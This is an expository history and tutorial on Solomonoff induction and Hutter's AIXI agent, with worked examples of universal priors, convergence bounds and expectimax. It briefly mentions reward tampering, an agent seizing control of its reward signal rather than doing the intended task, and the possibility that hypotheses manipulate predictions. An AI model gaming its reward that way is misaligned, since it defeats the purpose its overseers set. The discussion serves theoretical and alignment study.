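# AIXI, Solomonoff Induction and the Cognitive-Architecture Route to General Intelligence around 2000

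## Two research programmes for general intelligence around 2000

In April 2000 the German computer scientist Marcus Hutter published AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The agent begins with no knowledge of the world it acts in, weighs every world that a computer program could describe, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can carry out the calculation exactly. Around the same time Eliezer Yudkowsky, Ben Goertzel, Peter Voss and Pei Wang, working mostly in small companies and institutes, wrote blueprints for general intelligence that specified the parts of a mind and how those parts work together. Hutter and the blueprint writers all wanted a machine that could cope with problems its makers never foresaw, but they disagreed about what it would have to contain.

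### General intelligence as a goal

General intelligence was an unfashionable goal around 2000. Most AI researchers built programs for one job each, such as playing chess, diagnosing diseases or driving a car. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, call such work "narrow AI". Their alternative is software that solves many kinds of complex problem in many settings, and that learns to solve problems that were unknown when it was built. AI researchers had started out with that ambition in the 1950s but mostly dropped it because it proved so hard. Goertzel and Pennachin complain that by 2000 people treated it almost like building a perpetual motion machine.

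Researchers had tried to build general intelligence before. The early General Problem Solver program broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could handle each one. It solved puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi but learned nothing from them. Doug Lenat's Cyc project, which began in the mid-1980s, employed trained staff to enter human common sense as statements of formal logic. Goertzel and Pennachin think it produced a useful database but not much of a mind. They attribute the failure of Japan's Fifth Generation project to the lack of any theory of mind behind the engineering, and say the field then wrongly concluded that nobody should try to combine all the parts of a mind in one system. They were promoting such a system of their own, so these judgments are not neutral. Their objection to narrow AI is still reasonable, since the best way to build one mental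 ability by itself may be quite different from the best way to build it as part of a whole.

Hutter's colleague Jürgen Schmidhuber was also unhappy with the field, but because it lacked a theory rather than, as Goertzel complained, a whole mind. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber (2003) wrote that most AI systems of the previous fifty years were very limited, rested on rules of thumb, or both. A theory of ideal prediction had existed since the 1960s, but AI researchers had largely ignored it because its most general methods were impossible to compute.

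### The people

Hutter worked in particle physics and then at a medical software company before moving to AI. In 2000 he joined IDSIA, a research institute near Lugano, Switzerland, where Schmidhuber had a Swiss grant for the "Unification of Universal Induction and Sequential Decision Theory". The grant's title is a fair summary of AIXI. Decision theory covers how an agent should act when it knows the probabilities of what may happen, and the theory of induction that Ray Solomonoff began in the 1960s covers how it should predict when it doesn't know them. Hutter (2000) combined the two in a 62-page paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. A 13-page version, *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability and Sequential Decisions* (Hutter, 2000), followed in December, and the European Conference on Machine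 Learning accepted it the next year. One reviewer, whose comments Hutter put on his website, called it "obviously a definite accept" and thought that, if its claims were true, it might inspire the field for years.

Goertzel worked on a much larger scale. In 1997 he co-founded the company Intelligenesis, later Webmind, which planned to sell financial software while it built a thinking machine. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) called the goal "real AI", meaning a generally intelligent system that was self-aware and autonomous and combined perception, thought and action. *Digital Intuition*, the design manuscript by Goertzel, Wang and colleagues, credits the ideas and software of roughly 45 people in the company's AI divisions. Webmind closed in April 2001. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) described the experience as a "peculiar torture". He and Cassio Pennachin, another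 Webmind contributor, then worked on a new design, Novamente.

Pei Wang had been Webmind's first paid employee and its director of research, according to Goertzel. Wang also had his own system, NARS, which reasons with an unusual logic of uncertainty. Peter Voss was developing an architecture in which several kinds of neural network learn together. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had been publishing design documents since about 1998. His approach started from a new theory of how human thought is organised, whereas most of the others started from existing AI techniques.

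### Where the two groups met

These researchers read each other's work and argued in public. On 24 April 2002 Hutter announced his theory on the everything-list, a mailing list for people who take seriously the idea that all possible universes exist. He told them that his decision maker assumed only that a computable probability distribution generates the environment, which ought to suit the list. Wei Dai, the list's founder, replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers* (2002). He explained the model to the other members and raised an early form of the reward-tampering problem, in which an agent gains reward by controlling the reward signal instead of doing the intended task.

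Builders of general systems began discussing AIXI on the AGI mailing list that November. Goertzel explained that if intelligence means maximising some quantity while interacting with a changing environment, then Hutter had shown how to achieve it with infinite computing power, and the remaining problem was to do it with less time and memory. He doubted that Hutter's time-limited version would be of much practical use. Hutter kept extracts on his website, as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, including one member's estimate that the amount of computing required might be manageable, at least for a machine of human level. In 2003 Yudkowsky argued on the same list that a human could succeed at some fair challenges at which the time-limited version could not.

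Goertzel and Pennachin were by then collecting chapters for a book, and Goertzel's explanation of AIXI went into its introduction almost word for word. The working title was "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he asked friends for something less provocative, and Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in 1997, but Goertzel learned this only later. The book includes work from both camps. Schmidhuber has two chapters in it. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) sets out AIXI in about sixty pages, and Yudkowsky's "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" takes more than a hundred. Wang, Voss and the Novamente team describe their own designs. The book came out only in 2007, but its contents are several years older. The editors had accepted Schmidhuber's survey chapter in 2002, and Hutter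 dated his chapter January 2003.

Legg is the clearest personal link between the groups. Goertzel remembers him as a researcher "who had worked for me previously", which suggests he worked at Webmind. This fits the biographical note in the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?*, according to which Legg trained in mathematics, wrote software mostly for American AI companies, and returned to academia in 2003 for a doctorate. Hutter writes in *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page* that he hired Legg the same year. Legg therefore moved from Goertzel's group to Hutter's, but not directly, since Webmind had by then been closed for about two years.

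Legg and Hutter turned the theory of AIXI into a measure of intelligence, first in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005) and then at full length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) wrote that AIXI was not widely known in universities but had captured the imagination of the AGI community, where there was also some confusion about it.

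| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Goertzel and partners found Intelligenesis, later Webmind |
| About 1998 | Yudkowsky begins to publish design documents |
| 5 April 2000 | Hutter presents AIXI at IDSIA; the long report appears the same month |
| December 2000 | Hutter releases the short version |
| 2 April 2001 | Webmind closes |
| 6 September 2001 | Hutter presents AIXI at the European Conference on Machine Learning |
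| April 2002 | Hutter and Dai discuss AIXI on the everything-list |
| About 2002 | Legg suggests the title "Artificial General Intelligence" |
| November 2002 | The AGI mailing list takes up AIXI |
| 2003 | Yudkowsky challenges the time-limited version; Legg starts his doctorate with Hutter |
| 2005 | Hutter's book on universal AI appears; Legg and Hutter publish their first paper on measuring intelligence |
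| 2007 | Springer publishes *Artificial General Intelligence*; Legg and Hutter publish "Universal Intelligence" |

### Three questions

The contributors to the 2007 volume disagreed about what intelligence is, and some of their definitions lead to opposite conclusions about AIXI. Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. Hutter held that nearly every known facet of intelligence, from creativity to language, comes down to maximising some measure of success. Wang defined it as the ability to adapt with *insufficient* knowledge and resources. Goertzel and Pennachin observe that, by Goertzel's definition, AIXI and its time-limited version are the most intelligent programs in the book. By Wang's definition, neither is intelligent at all, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and the time-limited version gets its results by an absurdly wasteful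 search.

The second question is where an intelligent system's competence comes from. Hutter's agent has no module for vision, language or planning, and it has to learn whatever it can do in a particular world from experience there. The blueprint writers expected to design much of the machinery in advance. In support of this, Goertzel and Pennachin note that most people are bad at estimating probabilities in the abstract but much better when the same problem involves a familiar social situation, which suggests that the human mind relies heavily on specialised circuits. They guess that any machine with similarly limited resources will need specialised parts too, which leaves open how much of the specialisation a machine could learn for itself.

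Nobody has built AIXI, but it has found steady use in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay from that community, criticises AIXI but also calls it one of the most productive pieces of "exploratory engineering" in recent AI. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) presented AIXI as a model of a superintelligent agent. In November 2024, according to his publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, he gave a talk called "ASI Safety via AIXI", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.

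### Agents, probabilities and programs

A coin game from Legg's thesis introduces most of the few terms needed for all three questions. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins. Before they settle, the player guesses whether none, one or both will land heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise.

The player is the *agent*, which chooses actions. The *environment* is whatever receives those actions and returns something to the agent, so here it includes the coins, the person tossing them and the person paying out. In each round the environment returns a *percept*, which consists of an observation (how the coins fell) and a *reward*, a number that is 1 if the player wins the dollar and 0 otherwise. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards. The reward comes from outside the agent, so the agent does not judge for itself how well it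 is doing. Dai's objection of 2002 starts from this feature.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. "Always guess one" is a policy. So is "guess one, but switch to two if double heads has come up most often in the last twenty rounds".

The better policy depends on the coins. A *probability distribution* gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. For two fair coins, the chances of no heads, one head and two heads are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so guessing one earns 50 cents a round on average, and either of the other guesses earns 25. If both coins are bent so that each lands heads with probability p, two heads has probability p² and one head has probability 2p(1 − p). The first is larger whenever p is above 2/3, and the player should then always guess two. A player who knows p can work out the best guess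 by arithmetic, but one who doesn't has to learn about the coins while playing.

Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, says how to learn from evidence. For a hypothesis h and data D,

P(h | D) = P(D | h) · P(h) / P(D).

Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's prior, which is how probable it seemed beforehand, by the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. It then divides by the overall probability of the data, so that the results for all the hypotheses add up to 1. Legg works through the example of a coin that is either fair, two-headed or two-tailed, with a prior of 1/3 for each. Four tosses give four heads, which has probability 1/16 for a fair coin, 1 for a two-headed coin and 0 for a two-tailed coin. After the update, the fair coin has probability 1/17 and the two-headed coin 16/17. A tail on the next toss would reduce the two-headed coin's probability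 to zero and make the fair coin certain.

The rule needs a list of hypotheses and a prior for each, but it supplies neither. The choice is easy for a single coin, but it is not obvious which hypotheses to include for an agent that might find itself in any environment. Hutter followed Solomonoff in using computer programs as the hypotheses.

A *program* is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow mechanically. A short program can have a very long output. Hutter's example is a string of one million ones, which takes only a few words to describe, whereas a random string of the same length usually has to be written out bit by bit. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A *universal Turing machine* can run the program of any other Turing machine, much as one phone can run many different apps. One such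 machine is therefore enough to run every hypothesis on the list.

Hutter's theory makes only one assumption about the environment, which is that it is computable, meaning that some program can work out its responses or their probabilities. Schmidhuber defended this assumption by saying that without it "we could not even formally specify the environment". That is a little too strong, since mathematicians often define uncomputable things, such as the length of the shortest program for a given string. But the assumption is still far weaker than the usual one in earlier work on learning agents, that the best next action depends only on what the agent perceives at that moment.

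## Solomonoff induction as prediction from all programs

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting how a sequence will continue when nobody knows the process that produces it. Legg illustrates the difficulty with the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people expect 9 next, because these are the odd numbers. But the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) also gives 1, 3, 5, 7 for n = 1 to 4, and its fifth value is 33. Both hypotheses fit the data perfectly, so the reason for preferring 9 has to come from something other than the data.

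In the general problem, the data are a string of bits, which can represent anything that fits in a computer file. An unknown process μ gives each possible next bit a probability, which may depend on all the bits before it. μ(x) is the probability that the sequence starts with the string x, and μ(b | x) is the probability that the bit b follows x. The predictor is given x and produces its own probabilities for the next bit, which should be as close to μ's as possible. The predictor cannot influence what comes next. Legg compares this to predicting the movements of the planets, or the stock market when the investor doesn't have enough money to affect prices.

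### From McCarthy's question to Solomonoff's theorem

*Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* (Gács and Vitányi, 2011) describes how the idea took shape at the 1956 Dartmouth College summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, suggested there that every mathematical problem comes down to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff, a physicist by training, objected that predicting the continuation of a sequence does not fit this form. McCarthy wondered whether it might after all. If a machine printed the known part of the sequence and kept going, he suggested, the rest could be a reasonable extrapolation. The participants did not take the idea further. Many machines print the same beginning and then diverge, so prediction also requires deciding how much weight to give each machine.

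Solomonoff gave short programs more weight than long ones. He outlined the idea in a 1960 report and developed it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), warning in the abstract that the paper contained few rigorous results. The early versions had technical problems. For example, if every string of n bits gets the weight 2^(−n), the weights of all strings add up to infinity. Solomonoff at first avoided this with an ad hoc shrinking factor. The mathematician Leonid Levin found a cleaner definition around 1970. Using Levin's work, Solomonoff proved in *Complexity-based induction systems* (1978) that the predictions converge to the correct ones.

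### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Let U be the reference machine, the universal Turing machine on which all the programs run. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print x and stop:

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x },

where ℓ(p) is the length of the program p. The same definition works for infinite sequences, with programs that never stop. Legg compares a program in the language C that prints ones for ever, which takes one short line, with a program for the digits of π, which would be at least ten times as long. Solomonoff had the idea first, but his papers attracted little notice until Andrei Kolmogorov, who had reached it independently by 1964, began to cite them.

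For Solomonoff, complexity was only a step towards probabilities. Suppose someone feeds U a program made of coin flips, one bit per flip. Any particular program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its chance. The *universal prior* ξ(x) is the probability that the output of such a random program begins with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

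A program is minimal here if U finishes printing x only after reading the program's last bit. Without that condition, the sum would repeatedly count the same program with useless bits added at the end. The predicted probability that a 1 follows x is ξ(x1)/ξ(x).

Every program that prints x contributes to the sum, but the shortest one nearly determines the total. If that program has k bits, then −log₂ ξ(x) lies roughly between k − 2 log₂ k and k. Gács and Vitányi conclude that predicting from the shortest explanation is not too different from predicting from all of them.

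The proof of the convergence theorem needs a second way of writing the universal prior. Some programs print one fixed sequence. Others read a few bits of instructions and then use the remaining coin flips as a source of chance, so that in effect they sample from a probability distribution. Grouping the programs by the distribution ν that they sample from gives

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), summed over every ν that some program can sample from,

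where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν. The two versions of ξ agree to within a constant factor. In the second it is easy to see that ξ is a weighted average of hypotheses, with 2^(−K(ν)) as the prior of each.

### Epicurus, Ockham and Bayes

The universal prior combines three older ideas. One, from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, is to keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the data. Legg imagines a parent who comes home to find a chair against the fridge and fewer cookies in the jar. The daughter is the obvious suspect, but a very short burglar would leave the same traces, and becomes much more plausible if the television is missing too. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, so following Epicurus means giving every program a nonzero prior.

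Epicurus' principle doesn't help choose among the hypotheses that fit the data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. The time might be three o'clock if the watch is two hours slow, or ten in the morning if a friend has set it forward as a joke. Someone who believed all such explanations equally couldn't use the watch to tell the time. Ockham's razor, the principle of the medieval friar William of Ockham, favours the simplest explanation. It is vague without a definition of simplicity, and Kolmogorov complexity supplies one that applies to any computable hypothesis.

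Bayes' rule updates a prior as data arrive, but the traditional prior, which gives every hypothesis equal weight, has two problems. Infinitely many hypotheses cannot all have the same positive weight, because the total would be infinite. Even for a short list, the weights depend on how the options are divided. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gets 1/3 if the list is "fair, biased towards heads, biased towards tails" and 1/2 if the list is "fair, biased".

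Equal weights can also make a general law impossible to learn. If the proportion of ravens that are black is equally likely at the start to be any number between 0 and 1, the exact value 1 has probability zero, and it still does after a million black ravens. The universal prior avoids this problem because, if each black raven is recorded as a 1, a short program can print the endless string of ones. "All black" therefore starts with a positive weight, and each black raven can raise it.

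### A case with three hypotheses

Suppose there are only three hypotheses. "All ones" takes 3 bits, "alternating" (1010…) takes 4 and "fair coin" takes 2, so their weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/4. The data are 1111.

"All ones" gives 1111 probability 1 and contributes 1/8 to ξ(1111). "Alternating" requires a 0 as the second bit and contributes nothing. "Fair coin" gives every string of four bits probability 1/16, so it contributes 1/4 × 1/16 = 1/64. The total is 9/64, of which "all ones" accounts for 8/64, so its posterior probability is 8/9. The next bit is a 1 with probability 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18.

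Counting programs gives the same answer. The "fair coin" program copies its input to its output. Printing 1111 this way takes 2 bits for the copy instruction and 4 bits for the input 1111, so the full program is 6 bits long and has weight 2^(−6) = 1/64.

| Data so far | All ones | Alternating | Fair coin | Probability that the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 5/7 |
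| 1 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 11 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/6 |
| 111 | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | 9/10 |
| 1111 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |

In Legg's coin example, which used equal priors, four heads raised the probability of the two-headed coin to 16/17. "All ones" reaches only 8/9 here because the fair coin starts with twice its weight. If the fifth bit were 0, only the fair coin would remain, as it would in Legg's example, but the full universal prior would still include many alternatives, such as "four ones, then zeros".

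### Why the predictions converge

If the sequence is all ones, the three-hypothesis predictor assigns the wrong bit a probability of 2/7 at the first step, then 2/5, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. These probabilities add up to only about 1.07 over the whole infinite sequence. Solomonoff's convergence theorem gives a similar bound for every computable μ. The proof below follows Hutter's proof in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.

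The first step is *dominance*. In its second form, ξ(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of those terms belongs to the true process μ. The whole sum is at least as large as that one term:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) · μ(x).

However long and strange the data, ξ gives them at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the truth gives them. (Starting from the sum over programs adds a further constant factor that depends only on the reference machine.)

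The second step measures the error of each prediction by its *relative entropy*,

Σ μ(b | past) · ln [ μ(b | past) / ξ(b | past) ], summed over the two possible bits b.

The relative entropy is zero if the two predictions agree and positive if they differ. Totalling it over n steps means adding logarithms, which is the same as taking the logarithm of a product. The probabilities of the successive bits multiply to the probability of the whole string x, so the expected total is the expected value of ln [ μ(x) / ξ(x) ]. By dominance, the ratio in brackets is at most 2^(K(μ)), so the total relative entropy is at most ln 2 · K(μ), however large n is.

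The third step turns relative entropy into squared error. If μ gives a 1 the probability y and ξ gives it the probability z, a standard inequality says that 2(y − z)² is no larger than the relative entropy. The quantity 2(y − z)² is also the squared error added up over both possible bits. Summing over all steps gives the theorem:

expected total of (ξ(b | past) − μ(b | past))² ≤ ln 2 · K(μ) + a constant.

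An infinite series of squared errors can have a finite sum only if the errors shrink towards zero, so ξ's predictions approach μ's with probability 1. Gács and Vitányi illustrate this with a sequence that has the binary digits of π in the even places and random bits in the odd places. The universal predictor becomes nearly certain of the digits of π and gives each random bit a probability close to 1/2.

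For a sequence without any randomness, an even simpler argument limits the number of wrong guesses. Suppose a program of ℓ bits prints the sequence, and the predictor always guesses the more probable bit. Each time it is wrong, the correct bit had a probability of at most 1/2, so the value of ξ for the observed string falls by at least half. That value can never fall below 2^(−ℓ), so the predictor makes at most ℓ wrong guesses. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) derives a slightly looser limit of about 1.4ℓ from a more general result.

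In a random world, even someone who knows μ keeps making mistakes. Hutter showed that if that person makes E mistakes, Solomonoff's method makes at most H + √(4EH + H²) more, where H is about ln 2 · K(μ). Suppose a coin lands heads three quarters of the time, and describing it takes 100 bits. In a million tosses, someone who knows the bias and always predicts heads will be wrong about 250,000 times. Solomonoff's method will make at most about 8,400 more mistakes, or 3.4% more, and this maximum percentage keeps falling as the tosses continue. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), on learned universal predictors, still uses Solomonoff's total squared error as its main criterion.

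### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors occur. If K(μ) is 100 bits, it allows about 3,500 predictions that miss the right probability by 0.1, and these could come in the first hour or after a century of excellent predictions. A sequence of ones that switches to zeros at position 10^100 has a short program, and ξ will predict ones with great confidence until the switch. The theorem would also allow a hypothesis to predict well for years before its predictions became misleading, which matters for the later argument that hypotheses could manipulate the predictions.

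Solomonoff discussed such a jump in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2003). A system answers questions about algebra until its errors are small, but the errors become large again when the questions switch to linguistics. Solomonoff explained that a process that can answer both kinds of question has a much longer description, which raises the limit on total error. This is correct, but it is of little help to a user who has seen only the algebra, because the limit depends on the unknown process and nobody can calculate it beforehand.

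Convergence "with probability 1" allows exceptions, even among sequences that count as random for μ by a standard definition. *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences* constructs a version of the universal prior that fails to converge on one such sequence. The exceptions have a combined probability of zero.

### Models with continuous parameters

The theorem requires μ to be computable, but most biased coins are not. A coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, and for nearly all of these numbers no program can compute the digits. Most statistical models also have continuous parameters. In September 2026, Troiani and Murfet proved in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* that the universal prior still works for many of these models.

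A Bayesian who doesn't know the right parameter value averages over all possible values. The resulting probability of n data points, Z, is an integral over a continuous space, whereas ξ is a sum over separate programs. But an integral can be approximated by cutting the space into small cells and adding up their contributions, and Troiani and Murfet show that ξ contains such sums. For each model they construct a single program that chooses a cell by coin flips and generates a data point from the parameter value at its centre. As the program produces more data, it moves to smaller and smaller cells inside the first. The cells shrink fast enough that the error in the log-probability of the t-th data point is at most 1/t². These errors total at most π²/6, so the program matches Z to within a factor of about 5.2 for any amount of data. By dominance, the probability ξ assigns to the data is at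 least a constant fraction of Z.

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe had already worked out how Z behaves for large n when the data points are independent draws from one distribution. Combining the two results gives

−ln ξ(data) ≤ nL + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a constant.

Here nL is minus the logarithm of the probability the best parameter value assigns to the data. The other terms are the extra loss from not knowing that value in advance. In well-behaved models, the *learning coefficient* λ is half the number of parameters, and m is 1. For a coin of unknown bias, λ is 1/2, and the extra loss after a million tosses is about 7 plus the constant. In singular models, such as neural networks, many parameter values can give the same predictions, and λ and m depend on the geometry of the set of best values.

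According to the theorem, ξ does nearly as well as Bayesian learning with any model that meets certain conditions, including that the model never gives an outcome a probability too close to zero. The theorem gives only an upper bound, because a completely different program might explain the same data better. It connects two measures of simplicity, program length and the learning coefficient, but does not prove that they are the same or that trained neural networks behave like Solomonoff's predictor.

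### No program can compute the universal prior

Both K and ξ are uncomputable. Finding the shortest program for x would require trying all the shorter ones, but some of these run for an extremely long time or forever, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. A computer can still approach ξ(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding up the weights of those that print x, but there is no general way to tell how close the total is to ξ(x). *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2005) classes ξ as a function that no program can estimate to a chosen accuracy.

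Gács and Vitányi accept the criticism that the processes Solomonoff wants to predict are computable while his predictor is not, but they add that one cannot expect predictor and source to be equally limited. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence in which the next bit is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor gets every bit wrong, so only an uncomputable method can succeed on all computable sequences.

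According to one of Solomonoff's *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, his theory's incomputability "in no way inhibits its use for practical prediction". He advised finding a set of hypotheses with as much total weight as possible in the time available. The theory's practical record is mixed. Jorma Rissanen based the minimum description length method, a usable statistical procedure, on Solomonoff's work. But in the 1990s Solomonoff started a company to predict share prices with his theory and gave it up because, he said, "convergence was not fast enough". In *A General System for Machine Learning*, Vitányi calls the theory a partial solution to the problem of choosing a prior, with the caveat that it is uncomputable.

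### Probabilities that do not add up to one

Some programs print x and then nothing more, either because they stop or because they keep running without further output. Their weight counts towards ξ(x) but not towards ξ(x0) or ξ(x1), so the probabilities of the two possible next bits add up to less than 1. A function with this gap is called a *semimeasure*. Suppose the three-hypothesis example gains a fourth program, 5 bits long, that prints 1111 and stops. Then ξ(1111) rises from 9/64 to 11/64. The next bit is a 1 with probability 17/22 and a 0 with probability 1/22, and the remaining 4/22 is the probability that no bit follows.

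Solomonoff fixed this by dividing both probabilities by their sum, which restores 17/18 and 1/18, but one can then no longer approximate the result steadily from below. He argued about this for years with Levin and the mathematician Robert Solovay. Around 1992 Solovay proved that every such correction changes the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. Solomonoff later proved that, for his own version of the correction and a computable μ, the expected effect of these changes quickly approaches zero as the sequence gets longer. The choice makes little difference to the convergence theorem, since Hutter's error bounds hold with or without the correction.

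### The choice of reference machine

The complexity of a string depends on the reference machine, but only up to a point. Let U and V be two universal machines. Since U can run anything, some program makes it behave exactly like V. If this interpreter is c bits long, any program for V becomes a program for U with c extra bits at the front, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c.

The same argument works with the machines swapped, so the complexities they assign to a string never differ by more than a constant c, which is the same for every string. Solomonoff proved this *invariance theorem* in his early papers. In the convergence theorem, changing the machine therefore adds at most ln 2 · c to the limit on total error.

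That constant can be enormous. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes that a sufficiently poor choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large. If "all ones" needed 30 bits instead of 3 in the three-hypothesis example, it would match the weight of the fair coin only after 28 ones in a row, instead of after one. The predictions still converge eventually, but the invariance theorem guarantees very little for short strings, because anyone can design a universal machine on which a chosen string has a one-bit program.

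Solomonoff considered this dependence useful because it lets researchers build their prior knowledge into the reference machine. They can give short codes to the concepts that seem likely to be useful, and if the guess is good, K(μ) falls and so does the error. This is reasonable, but it means the universal prior is no longer a neutral starting point, and a researcher who builds in the wrong concepts will need more data to recover. A pure predictor does recover eventually, because its mistakes don't affect what it observes next. An agent that acts on its predictions may not, because a bad reference machine can lead it to avoid the experiences that would correct it.

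## The AIXI agent and its time-bounded version

Unlike a predictor, an agent has to decide what to do with its probabilities. Hutter built AIXI in two steps. He first described the best possible agent for a known environment μ. This was ordinary decision theory, and in April 2000 he wrote that there was "nothing remarkable or new" in it. The new step was to replace μ with the universal prior ξ.

### An agent that knows its environment

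In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which contains a reward rₖ. An agent that knows μ can work out μ(e | past, a), the probability of percept e if it takes action a after a given past. If it counts rewards up to cycle m, it can find its best action by working backwards from that cycle.

In cycle m nothing comes afterwards, so the best action is simply the one with the highest expected reward. One cycle earlier, an action is worth its expected reward plus whatever the agent can expect to earn in the last cycle, and this second amount depends on the percept that arrives in between. The same reasoning works for every earlier cycle. If V(past) is the most that the agent can expect to earn from now on, then

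V(past) = max over a of Σ over e of μ(e | past, a) · ( r + V(past, a, e) ),

and V is zero after cycle m. The agent maximises over actions because it controls them, and averages over percepts because it doesn't. Computer scientists call this method *expectimax*. The tree of possible futures grows very quickly. With two actions, four possible percepts and a horizon of ten cycles, it already has 8¹⁰ branches, or about a billion.

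Hutter uses chess to show why the horizon matters. Suppose each cycle is one move, and the only reward is a 1 for winning a game. With a horizon of one cycle, all moves look equally good until the agent can give checkmate. Adding small rewards for captured pieces hardly helps, because the agent will take a pawn even if it then loses its queen on the next move. If the horizon is much longer than a game, the agent tries to win as many games as it can, as fast as it can.

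Most methods of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, rely on meeting the same situation repeatedly. Hutter couldn't assume this, because he wanted an agent whose percepts might be video images. He had in mind a lifetime of up to 2³² cycles (about four billion) and 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and percept, so the agent would almost never see exactly the same thing twice. He therefore treated the whole past as the agent's current state, which means that no state ever recurs. The formula for V still works, since μ gives a probability after every possible past. But an agent that doesn't know μ cannot learn it by counting what happened on earlier visits to the same state.

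### Replacing μ with the universal prior

AIXI doesn't know μ, so it uses ξ. The universal prior for sequences adds up the weights of all programs that print a given string. An environment also responds to what the agent does, so here the programs read the agent's actions as input. Each program has to print the percept for cycle k before it reads the action for cycle k + 1, since a world cannot react to something the agent has yet to do. With this change,

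ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), summed over every program q that prints e₁…eₘ when it reads a₁…aₘ.

Putting this in place of μ and writing out all the cycles gives the AIXI formula:

action in cycle k = arg max_aₖ Σ_eₖ max_aₖ₊₁ Σ_eₖ₊₁ … max_aₘ Σ_eₘ (rₖ + … + rₘ) · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The term 2^(−ℓ(q)) is the weight of one possible world, described by a program q that is ℓ(q) bits long. Σ_q adds up the weights of all the programs that reproduce the history so far and then produce one particular future. The bracket (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the total reward in that future. Each Σ over a percept averages over what the environment might return, and each max picks the best action for the situation that has arisen by then. The "arg max" at the front gives the best action rather than its value. AIXI takes this action, receives a real percept and repeats the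 calculation in the next cycle.

AIXI learns by what Hutter describes as elimination, and has no separate procedure for learning. A program that gets even one percept wrong drops out of the sum permanently, and the remaining programs then make up a larger share of the total. Noisy worlds cause no special difficulty, because a program can include a supply of random bits, as the "fair coin" program did for Solomonoff's predictor.

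AIXI can also be defined in terms of whole policies instead of single actions. Under this definition, it scores each policy by running it against every program that fits the past, multiplying the reward the policy earns in each by that program's weight, and adding up the results. It then follows the policy with the highest total. Hutter proved that the two definitions always choose the same actions. The single-action definition is better for working through examples, and the policy definition is the starting point for the time-bounded version. The name AIXI comes from "AIξ", which Hutter suggested writing without the Greek letter.

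### When it pays to explore

Suppose an agent has two buttons. Button L always pays 0.6. Button R pays 0 in world A and 1 in world B, and the agent doesn't know which world it is in. World A has weight 3/4 and world B has weight 1/4. (These could be the weights of three programs, with lengths of one and two bits for A and two bits for B.)

One press of R gives an average reward of 1/4, and one press of L gives 0.6, so an agent that considers only the next reward will always press L. But pressing R once also shows which world the agent is in. If R gives a reward, the agent can keep pressing it, and otherwise it can go back to L.

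Suppose n cycles remain. In world A, trying R first loses 0.6 once. In world B, it gains 0.4 in each of the n cycles, because R yields 1 and L yields 0.6. The expected loss is 3/4 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the expected gain is 1/4 × 0.4 × n = 0.1n. The gain is larger when n is more than 4.5, so the agent tries R only if at least five cycles remain.

| Cycles remaining | Always L | Try R first |
|---|---|---|
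| 1 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 2.35 |
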